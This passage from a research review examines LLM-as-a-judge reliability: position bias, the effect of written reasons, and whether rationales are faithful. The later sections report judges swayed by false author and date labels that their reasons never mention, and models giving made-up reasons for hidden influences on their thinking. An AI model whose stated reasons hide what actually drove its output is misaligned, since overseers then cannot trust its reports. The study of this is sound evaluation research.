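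Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so the flip rate reflects both chance and position bias. The study's evidence of position bias is weak. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, answer A won most of the 50 calls on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first slot. But GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A, so it may have preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

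A single call matched the majority of all 50 repeated calls 86.6% of the time. Three calls raised this to about 90%, and 11 calls to 95%. For the 15 questions with an average flip rate of at least 10%, the judges needed 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 calls were not enough for 95%. Setting the temperature to zero cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Even a stable majority can depend on how the prompt is worded. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

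### Measurements from 2026

*BayesJudge*, published in October 2026, estimates a separate position effect for each judge. Three models compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders at temperature zero. They answered with a single letter, indicating the better summary or a tie, and gave no reasons. The last column below converts the estimated effect into the chance that the judge would choose the first of two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

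| Judge | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Chance of choosing the first of two equal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 pairs | 68 pairs | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 pair | 794 pairs | 1% |

Haiku reversed on almost 80% of the pairs, which chance alone can't explain. If a judge chooses summary X with probability *p* in each order, and the two calls are independent, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this ceiling to identify judges that follow position. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability *q* reverses with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma, a judge in that study, reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a *q* of about 0.88. Below 50%, the reversal rate alone doesn't distinguish position bias from chance.

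Lech Mazur built a test from 193 pairs of almost identical stories. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made the same small change to the same short story. Twenty-seven judges compared the pairs in both orders without seeing the request for the change. According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the benchmark's published files, each judge rated both stories from 1 to 7 and named a winner or a tie. The required output had no room for an explanation.

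The median judge changed its winner when the order was swapped on 44.8% of the pairs for which it named a winner in both orders. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66% (@LechMazur, 2026). A judge that ignored the content would reach 66% if it picked one particular slot about 79% of the time. On average, the judges chose the first story shown in 63.3% of cases, although Mistral Large 3 leaned towards the second.

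A low reversal rate on this test may only mean that the judge often didn't name a winner. Xiaomi's MiMo reversed on 19.8% of its decisive pairs, but it named a winner in both orders on only 54.9% of all pairs. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did better, with few reversals and many decisive verdicts.

The benchmark ran each judge only once in each order, so the results don't show how much of the 44.8% is due to chance. People didn't judge the same stories, so it is also unknown how often human readers would reverse their verdicts.

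Other results from 2026 show much less dependence on order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), eight judges compared answers from LLMBar, a test set in which one answer follows the instructions better than the other. The smallest judge named, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, while models from the company MiniMax changed 11.7% to 14.7%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, partly because every reversal includes one wrong verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapping the answers changed one to six verdicts per 100 beyond chance for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

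### Why the recent results seem to conflict

The studies differ in their judges, prompts and pairs, and in what they count as a change.

| Source | Judges | Pairs | Judge's output | Verdicts that change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* | Five LLMs of 2026 | A preferred and a rejected answer to a user's question | Short explanation, then a verdict | 1–6%, beyond chance |
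| *BayesJudge* | Three LLMs | News summaries from 16 systems | One letter | 11–80%, reversals only |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four LLMs | Summaries of nearly equal length | Forced choice and strength of preference | 24–53% |
| Mazur's benchmark, as described in *Ingest* | 27 LLMs | Two edits of one story | Two ratings, then a verdict | Median 45% of decisive pairs |

Some of the gap comes from how changed verdicts are counted. The figure of one to six per 100 leaves out changes that also occur when the judge receives the same prompt twice. Mazur's figure includes those changes but leaves out pairs with a tie in either order. These differences can't explain GPT-5.4's reversal rate of 66%, which is higher than random variation alone would produce.

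How close the answers are in quality explains more about why verdicts change with the order. The best evidence comes from studies that changed the pairs but kept the judge and prompt the same. In 2023, GPT-4's verdict changed with the order for 46.3% of one set of pairs and 5.0% of another. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on the research proposals in the previous section. Its verdict changed far more often when it compared proposals from the two best models than when it compared proposals from the best and the weakest.

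Judges have also improved. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested judges from 2024 and 2026 on the same 439 pairs with the same instructions, so easier pairs can't explain why fewer verdicts changed when the order was swapped. But those pairs already had a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-5.4 was a strong model in April 2026, yet it had the worst result on Mazur's nearly identical stories. None of the judges named here from Mazur's test was among the five 2026 judges in the other study, so the two results don't show how the newest judges would handle such stories.

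Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its verdict on almost 80% of pairs when it could write only one letter, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, was among the five stable judges that wrote a short explanation. It's unclear how much of this difference is due to the prompt, because the model and the pairs also changed.

A developer who compares a strong model with a weak one can therefore expect few reversals from a current judge. Comparing two versions of the same model is closer to Mazur's test, and the developer can't infer much about the reversal rate there from a low rate on easier pairs.

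### What causes the bias?

One proposed cause is the way language models process a prompt. Most use causal attention, which means the model's representation of each word can draw only on the words before it, so early text can influence how the model processes everything that follows. Zarei and colleagues cite research that found a bias towards early positions in causal attention, and evidence that models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt. But these are general findings about how models handle text, and together they could explain a preference for either the first or the second answer.

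Zarei and colleagues' own experiment makes a simple version of this explanation less likely. They placed the article either before or after the two summaries. A judge drawn to early text, or to late text, should favour the same position in both layouts. Only GPT-4o-mini did so, favouring the second summary in both. The other three judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed its verdict in favour of the first summary 52 times as often as in favour of the second.

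Being next to the article doesn't explain the bias in general either. The prompt in *BayesJudge* also put the article first, yet all three judges leaned towards the second summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 overwhelmingly. Both studies measured only verdicts, so neither shows that attention caused the bias.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judge falls back on position when it can't tell which summary is better. This fits the evidence that reversals are more common on close pairs, but their similarity measurements offer less support. The summaries' average similarity was 0.876 on pairs with reversals and 0.868 on pairs with consistent verdicts, where 1 means that two texts have the same numerical representation. Zarei and colleagues explain that nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, which left little difference in similarity to detect. Two summaries can also be similar in wording and meaning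 but differ in quality, for example if one gets an important number wrong.

A constant position bias could produce the same pattern without any fallback. In the model from the previous section, a bias of the same strength on every pair causes more reversals on close pairs, because there is less difference in quality to outweigh it. If the fallback explanation is right, the bias should also grow stronger as the difference in quality shrinks. Testing this would require the judge's probabilities in both orders, on pairs whose difference in quality is known from another source.

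## Does writing reasons before the verdict improve it?

Writing reasons before the verdict often improves it, but the benefit depends on the judge and the task. Reasons help most when the judge has something to check, such as a calculation or a program, and add little on easy comparisons. They can also hide how close a decision was, and they don't reliably remove position bias.

### How reasons could help or hurt

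A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A judge that must start with "A" or "B" has to finish the whole comparison before writing its first token. If it writes reasons first, it can split the work into steps. Suppose a user wants an email of under 100 words that mentions an order number. The judge can check each answer for length and the order number, then base its verdict on those checks.

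Writing reasons first can also make the verdict worse. If the judge's first sentence is "Answer A is more thorough", the rest of its text may just argue for A. The reasons can also be wrong. In the question about Benjamin's books, GPT-4 wrote out its working and still arrived at the wrong total given in one of the answers.

Reasons can also hide uncertainty. A judge that leans 60–40 towards A may write a paragraph in favour of A, which makes the verdict "A" almost certain. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes this problem in judges that were allowed to answer that the evidence conflicts. The judges had to write their reasoning first, which committed them to an answer before the verdict, so the probabilities of the verdict words couldn't show whether they had considered another answer.

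Reasons written after the verdict can't change it. They also explain only the verdict that the judge happened to give, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, also produce text before the verdict, often called thinking. It can affect the verdict, but the user may never see it. A reasoning model may think at length even when the prompt asks for only a letter. The next section covers whether the reasons or the thinking show what decided the verdict.

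### Judges with thinking switched on and off

Some models let a developer turn thinking on or off, so the same model can judge with and without it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs from RewardBench, a collection of almost 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They judged every pair in both orders. The table shows the results for the largest model. The consistency figures come from a sample of 1,000 pairs.

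| Category | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Swap consistency, off | Swap consistency, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Thinking before the verdict raised average accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points and took 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt raised it by only 4.5 points and took eight times the computation. On safety, a written list of criteria worked better than thinking, with 95.3% accuracy. The list described what a proper refusal contains, which longer thinking might not produce. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without thinking.

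Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to distractions. When another model padded the rejected answers with redundant text, consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, consistency was 91.8% with thinking and 86.6% without. Naming a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, was a partial exception, since thinking then lowered consistency on hard chat from 85.7% to 83.7%.

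Swap consistency improved most in the reasoning category, where accuracy also rose most, and did not improve on ordinary chat. This suggests that thinking helped mainly by making the better answer easier to recognise. In the log-odds model from earlier, that means a larger quality difference *d*, which reduces reversals even if the bias toward the first slot, *b*, stays the same. The study doesn't separate changes in *d* from changes in *b*.

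The judge with thinking off also wrote some text, roughly a quarter as much as the thinking judge on chat pairs, going by Jayarao and colleagues' estimates of computation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a judge that returns only a letter would do.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and its successor RewardBench 2. As before, thinking helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures, the thinking judge had considered things irrelevant to the question. Larger models also gained less, because their accuracy without thinking was already higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small model to decide which pairs were worth the extra computation.

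*Multi-Crit* (2025) found a similar effect of size in judges that read both images and text. Thinking gave a clear benefit to models with 8 billion parameters but little to those with around 30 billion. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested written explanations by comparing a prompt that asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict with one that forbade it. Removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

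The order of the answers can affect a judge's thinking. *Tampered ML* (2026) had judges choose between an original machine-learning research proposal and a tampered version. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models thought for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second, a difference that a swap check on the verdicts alone would not detect.

### When leaving out the reasons works better

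Wang, Zhang and Choi reached a less favourable conclusion about reasons. They tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. They also compared taking the model's most likely score or verdict with averaging all the possible ones, weighted by the probability the model gives each.

Suppose a judge that scores two answers separately, without explaining, gives X a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8, and gives Y a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so they tie, but if we compare average scores, X wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the judge writes an explanation first, it may end up almost certain of a 7 for each answer, and X's lead in the averages disappears.

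When the judges gave no explanation, the most likely scores for the two answers were equal on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On these pairs, the average score was still higher for the right answer about 70% of the time. Across all the judges and settings, the average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Explanations made the probabilities much more concentrated. When GPT-4o picked a winner on RewardBench, its verdict (on a scale from 0 to 1) had a standard deviation of 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. The table shows how explanations affected accuracy when the average is used.

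| Judge and task on RewardBench | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring each answer separately | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, picking a winner | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each answer separately | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, picking a winner | 74.2% | 68.6% |

Leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 comparisons when the judges gave scores. Explanations usually helped when the judges picked a winner, and the small models did much worse without them. GPT-4o on RewardBench was the exception, but on MT-Bench it did slightly better with an explanation (87.3%) than without one (85.9%).

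The advantage of leaving out reasons depends partly on using the judge's probabilities for each score. For Llama's separate scores, the advantage was 6.6 points with the probability-weighted average and 2.6 points with the most likely score. A developer who sees only the final text, and not the probabilities, therefore gets less of the benefit.

Probabilities also help when the two orders disagree. With a tie option and explanations, Llama was 56.7% accurate when the developer took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two. It was 73.1% accurate when the developer averaged the probabilities over both orders before taking the most likely verdict. When the verdicts conflicted, the judge was often surer in one order than in the other, and averaging uses that difference. The gain from using both orders can be much smaller for newer judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated,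 but Biased?*, averaging both orders instead of using one changed the accuracy of judges that return probabilities by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Explanations left the average size of GPT-4o's position bias about the same but made large shifts more common. When it picked a winner on RewardBench, its probabilities differed between the two orders by an average of about 0.09 with or without an explanation. The average squared difference, which gives more weight to large gaps, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. With explanations, the order usually didn't affect the judge, but occasionally it reversed the verdict completely.

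*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found something similar in models that chose between economic options instead of judging answers. When asked to explain first, four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters all showed a stronger estimated position bias, and in one the bias changed direction. Their choices also generally became less random, so part of the increase may come from the same concentration of probabilities.

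These results don't contradict the Qwen3 studies. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason at length, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked ordinary chat models for a brief explanation, using one prompt for each kind of judgment. They also read the probabilities after a single explanation. Averaging the verdicts from many runs might recover the lost uncertainty, but they didn't test this.

A judge's final verdict can leave out much of the information the model has computed internally. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used small classifiers to read judges' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. On RewardBench 2, the classifiers picked the better answer 90.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the judges' own verdicts. On the harder questions in JudgeBench, the figures were 54.8% and 51.6%, so there was little extra information to recover.

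### Reasons, ties and closely matched summaries

Zarei and colleagues combined written reasons with a tie option. They used the summaries described earlier, which four large open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) wrote for 200 Guardian articles. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Length had to be controlled first, because the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons with a winner in the first drafts. Every summary was then limited to about 10% of its article's length. A program counted the words, and the model rewrote its summary until it fitted. Afterwards, the longer summary won 57% of the time, although the average gap between winner and loser was only about one word. Part of the original 74% was probably due to important facts missing from the shorter summaries rather than to bias, since half of GLM-4.5-Air's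 first drafts were less than a quarter of the target length.

With length controlled, the judges still preferred the summary next to the article, as described earlier, in seven of eight settings (four judges, each with the article first or last). The preference was very small for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last. GPT-5-mini chose the second summary in both orders on 11.7% of pairs when the article came first and on 40.2% when it came last.

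Offering "Equal" as a third choice reduced full reversals in seven of the eight settings, but in six of them the total share of pairs with different outcomes in the two orders went up, because judges often answered "Equal" in only one order. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs, but adding the option still raised its disagreement rate from 53.2% to 69.8%.

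Zarei and colleagues then had the judges compare the summaries separately on four criteria: factual consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some runs, the judge first wrote a separate "reflection" on each summary, with a short paragraph per criterion, without naming a winner. The comparison step received the same two reflections in both orders. This design prevents the judge from choosing a side while it writes its reasons.

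The table gives the percentage of pairs whose outcome differed between the two orders, including pairs with a tie in only one order. "Plain choice" means a single overall verdict without a tie option. The next four columns combine the results for the four criteria.

| Judge, position of article | Plain choice | Criteria only | Criteria + reflection | Criteria + Equal | Criteria + both | Winner coverage with both |
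|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first | 28.0 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 44.7 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, last | 45.9 | 82.2 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, first | 27.1 | 40.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, last | 48.6 | 49.9 | 34.5 | 52.8 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, first | 25.2 | 32.8 | 40.9 | 19.1 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, last | 23.7 | 34.1 | 39.2 | 21.8 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
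| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 53.2 | 40.3 | 45.1 | 35.6 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, last | 32.7 | 37.5 | 30.9 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

Using reflection and the Equal option together reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with judging by criteria alone. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4%.

This improvement looks larger because the baseline is judging by criteria alone, which produced more disagreement than a plain choice in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the plain choice, the combined method lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate from 45.9% to 36.4% when the article came last, but raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% when the article came first. The combined method had less disagreement than the plain choice in the other seven settings, although giving one overall verdict and judging four separate criteria are slightly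 different tasks.

Much of the new agreement consists of ties. With both changes, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same summary as the winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. In the setting where disagreement fell most, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini picked the same winner in both orders halved, from 17.8% to 8.9%. When it picked a winner in both orders, its two choices differed 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

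Many of these ties may be right, since most of the double ties were on fluency and coherence, and large models usually write fluent summaries. The summaries differed more in informativeness. On that criterion, with the article last, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the same winner in both orders on 68.6% of pairs and reversed its choice on 7.3%. GPT-4o-mini chose the same winner on only 11.9% and reversed on 20.7%. The low combined coverage therefore doesn't show how much the judges differed.

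The effect of the reasons alone is less clear. Without the Equal option, adding reflections reduced disagreement in five settings and increased it in three, including both settings with GPT-OSS-120b. With the option, reflections reduced disagreement in all eight. Zarei and colleagues compared changes in full reversals with the variation from repeating or slightly rewording a prompt. Adding reflections produced a change larger than that variation in only 6 of 16 comparisons, while adding the Equal option to judging by criteria did so in all 16. The evidence that the Equal option reduced reversals is therefore stronger than the evidence that the written reasons did.

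When GPT-OSS-120b gave overall verdicts on 50 of the articles, its share of "Equal" answers fell from 12.7% at the lowest hidden-thinking setting to 2.3% at the highest. Each setting was run only once, but the drop suggests that how often a judge calls a tie depends on more than how similar the answers are.

The study used no human labels, so it can't show whether reflections made the verdicts more accurate or whether people would also call the tied summaries equal.

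## Do the written reasons show what decided the verdict?

The written reasons often don't show what decided the verdict. Researchers have changed judges' verdicts by adding irrelevant labels to the answers, and the labels seldom appeared in the judges' reasons. The reasons can still be useful because a developer can check parts of them against the answers.

### Faithful, correct and persuasive

A rationale is faithful if it names what decided the verdict. It is correct if its statements about the answers are true and justify the verdict. It is persuasive if it convinces a reader.

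Suppose a judge picks an answer because it is longer, but writes that the answer explains the tax rules more clearly. If the answer is clearer, the rationale is correct and probably persuasive, but not faithful. A rationale can also be faithful but wrong, as GPT-4's faulty working on the question about Benjamin's books may well have been.

Persuasive explanations can mislead other models too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Judges that had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when one was added, compared with 10% when the added text gave the answer no support.

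Faithfulness is hard to test directly, because nobody can list everything that influenced a verdict. Researchers therefore change an irrelevant detail, such as a label naming an answer's author, and leave the answers themselves unchanged. If the verdict changes, the label influenced it, and a faithful rationale would mention it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls a judge "cue-invariant" if such changes affect neither its verdict nor measurable features of its explanation. The paper treats this as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that ignored every label but always chose the longer answer could pass the test, even if its explanations gave "depth" rather than length as the reason.

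### Earlier findings on explanations

Researchers found unfaithful explanations in language models before they looked for them in judges. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, summarise two of the main studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards an answer and found that the models' explanations justified that answer without revealing the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

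A model's later account of its thinking can also be unfaithful. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into models' thinking, then asked why their answers had left out something they normally included. A judge model sorted the replies by whether they disclosed the hint's influence, gave another, made-up reason or avoided the question.

Public evidence on the newest models is incomplete because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but their tests and reporting differ. A result for one kind of hint may also not apply to another, since *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that faithfulness depends on where and how the model receives the hint.

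### False labels for author and date

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as pairwise judges. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added false labels below each pair, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels but left the texts in place, so a constant preference for one position can't explain a change in verdict.

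| Judge and dataset | First text chosen when labelled new | First text chosen when labelled old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

A difference of 30 points means at least 30 of the 100 choices changed. The true number may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Author labels also affected the choices. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 18 points more often when the labels credited it to a human expert and the other answer to an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. On LitBench, Gemini favoured stories labelled as human-written over those labelled as LLM-written by 22 points.

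No rationale mentioned a label. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

However, the prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the result applies only to explanations a judge writes after its verdict. The prompt also asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which invites comments on the text rather than an account of what influenced the judge. Judges that reason first might mention the labels more often, but the study didn't test this.

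*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges and the same output format, found that the reasons sometimes mention the labels. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date labels in 57% of its rationales, but swapping them still moved its choices by 32 points. On LitBench, it mentioned them in only 5% of rationales, and its choices moved by 29 points. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on LitBench moved by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date labels.

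Labels for the authors' ethnicity showed the opposite pattern. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 rationales, although swapping them moved its choices by only 3 points. So a judge may mention a label that had almost no effect and leave out one that decided many verdicts. Searching the rationales for suspicious words would therefore be a poor way to find bias, and a developer learns more by changing the suspected influence and judging the pair again.

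### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues tried to prevent after-the-fact justification by making the judge collect evidence before it could state a preference. Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to the text that supports it. The judge gives no scores and no verdict yet.
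2. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only these notes.
3. The scores are added up to give a ranking, and the judge justifies it from the notes.

They compared this with asking the judge for a direct verdict followed by a short explanation, and with asking it to evaluate the same four criteria before deciding. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most tests used two paraphrases of one summary, both written by the same LLM. They labeled one as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of an older program that extracts sentences.

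In one test, the judge saw misleading labels, gave a verdict, then learned the true labels and judged again. The table gives the range across the five models for this and other tests. The shifts are changes in the share of verdicts favoring the altered summary.

| Result | Direct verdict | Four criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed after the true labels were revealed | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
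| Ties when there were no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Shift towards a summary with padding | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards a summary with a confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Padding and a confident tone swayed the models more when they judged by criteria than when they gave a direct verdict. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns credit under criteria such as fluency. Padding might similarly earn credit for completeness. However, their printed prompt for judging by criteria asks for the verdict before the explanation, so it is unclear how much the models reasoned before deciding. This may partly explain why the result differs from that of the Qwen3 study in the previous section, in which thinking made a judge less sensitive to padding.

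Most of the evidence-first judges' stability comes from ties, which leave few preferences for a label to change. With misleading labels, these judges called a tie on 82% to 92% of pairs, while the direct judges never did. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a tie was usually reasonable. But because the summaries in each pair were nearly identical, the results can't show whether the method picks the right winner when one summary is better.

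### Labels or order?

In the direct verdicts, adding labels may have strengthened a preference for whatever the prompt called summary 1. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 on 550 of 1,000 pairs without labels, on all 1,000 with the true labels, and on all 1,000 with the labels swapped. If it had trusted one label more than the other, the swap should have moved its choices to summary 2. Zephyr-7B showed the same pattern. Tapwal and colleagues say that they randomised the order of the summaries, but these counts don't separate the two orders.

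The changes after the true labels were revealed are also hard to interpret. With direct verdicts, Mistral-7B changed its choice on 76% of pairs. If these were the same pairs, it was moving away from summary 1, which it had chosen every time when it saw the true labels from the start. It may have changed its answer because the new message implied a mistake, whatever the labels said. Asking the judge again without new labels would help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of being asked again.

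The study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. Sampling error on 1,000 pairs would be only about 3 points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between 22% and 76% on its own. It is less certain that the result would hold for other prompts, larger models or tasks other than summarisation.

One of the measures also looks wrong. To measure how much an explanation changed while the verdict stayed the same, the study uses

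$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

where *x* and *y* are numerical representations of the two explanations, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The reported averages for the label tests are 0.75 to 0.81. These values require a cosine of −0.5 or lower, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The changes in verdicts are better evidence than these figures.

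### Checking a rationale that quotes the answers

When a judge quotes the answers, readers can check parts of its rationale. Suppose a shop's customer service team asks for a reply about a late parcel. The reply must apologise, give the new delivery date of 14 May and offer to refund the postage. Answer X does all three. Answer Y apologises, but gives the date as 15 May and offers no refund. The judge chooses X and writes: "X is more complete. It says 'We will refund your postage today', while Y offers no refund."

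| Check | In this example | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation exists | Search X for the quoted words | A program |
| It supports the point | See whether X really offers a refund, without a condition in the next sentence | A person or another LLM |
| The point bears on the criterion | See whether the request asked for a refund | A person or another LLM |
| Removing the passage changes the verdict | Delete the sentence from X and judge again in both orders | A program can run the test, but the result needs interpretation |

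A simple text search can reject genuine quotations. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) had a judge decide whether AI assistants' answers broke professional codes of ethics and quote the offending passage. An exact search found the quotation in the answer for 62% of 1,343 verdicts. Most of the failures occurred because the judge had left out formatting symbols, such as those that mark bold text. A search that ignored formatting and allowed shortened or reordered quotations found 94%. Only 85 quotations did not occur in the answer at all.

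A quotation also can't prove that something is missing. A program could search Y for the word "refund", but the search wouldn't find "we will return your delivery charge". To confirm that Y offers no refund, someone has to read all of it.

**Judging support and relevance.** A real quotation may not support the judge's point. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses another LLM to check whether a medical claim overstates the cited passage or adds something the passage doesn't mention. This second LLM may also be unreliable. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLMs rated whether passages from legal documents were sufficient to explain a case's outcome. They often disagreed about the same document, but the test included only 30 documents.

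A developer can test whether a judge's verdict depends on the criterion in its prompt by changing the criterion and keeping the answer the same. Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that their judge said broke a rule and replaced the rule with one from another profession's code. The verdict changed to "no violation" for 91% of them. The figure was lower, at 69%, when the replacement came from the same code, partly because some of those rules also applied to the answer. The verdicts therefore depended on the rule in the prompt, but this doesn't show that the judge applied the rule correctly.

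**Removing the cited passage** is the only one of the four checks that tests whether the passage influenced the verdict. If the judge no longer prefers X after the refund sentence is deleted, the sentence probably mattered. Deleting it also shortens X, so the developer should compare the result with the result of deleting an unimportant sentence of similar length.

If the judge still prefers X, the rationale may be faithful, because Y's wrong date could be enough on its own for X to win. The developer can correct Y's date and test X with and without the refund sentence. If X wins with it and ties without it, the refund sentence was enough to decide the verdict once the dates matched.

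Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, found this problem in explanations of decisions made by fixed rules. One family was refused public housing because its assets were too high and because it owned a suitable home. An LLM's explanation cited only the assets. That reason was true, but reducing the assets would not have changed the decision, so a removal test that deleted only that reason would wrongly suggest that it played no part. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% cited nothing that the person could change to reverse the refusal.

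### Evidence that the judge leaves out or overrides

A rationale can pass all these checks and still be one-sided. If X has the right date but a rude tone, a judge can quote the date accurately and never mention the tone. *Cherry-pick Override* studied a similar failure in fact-checking. Four judges read evidence for and against a claim and could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "insufficient". The prompt described the "conflicting" option in detail, told the judges not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side, and gave three examples.

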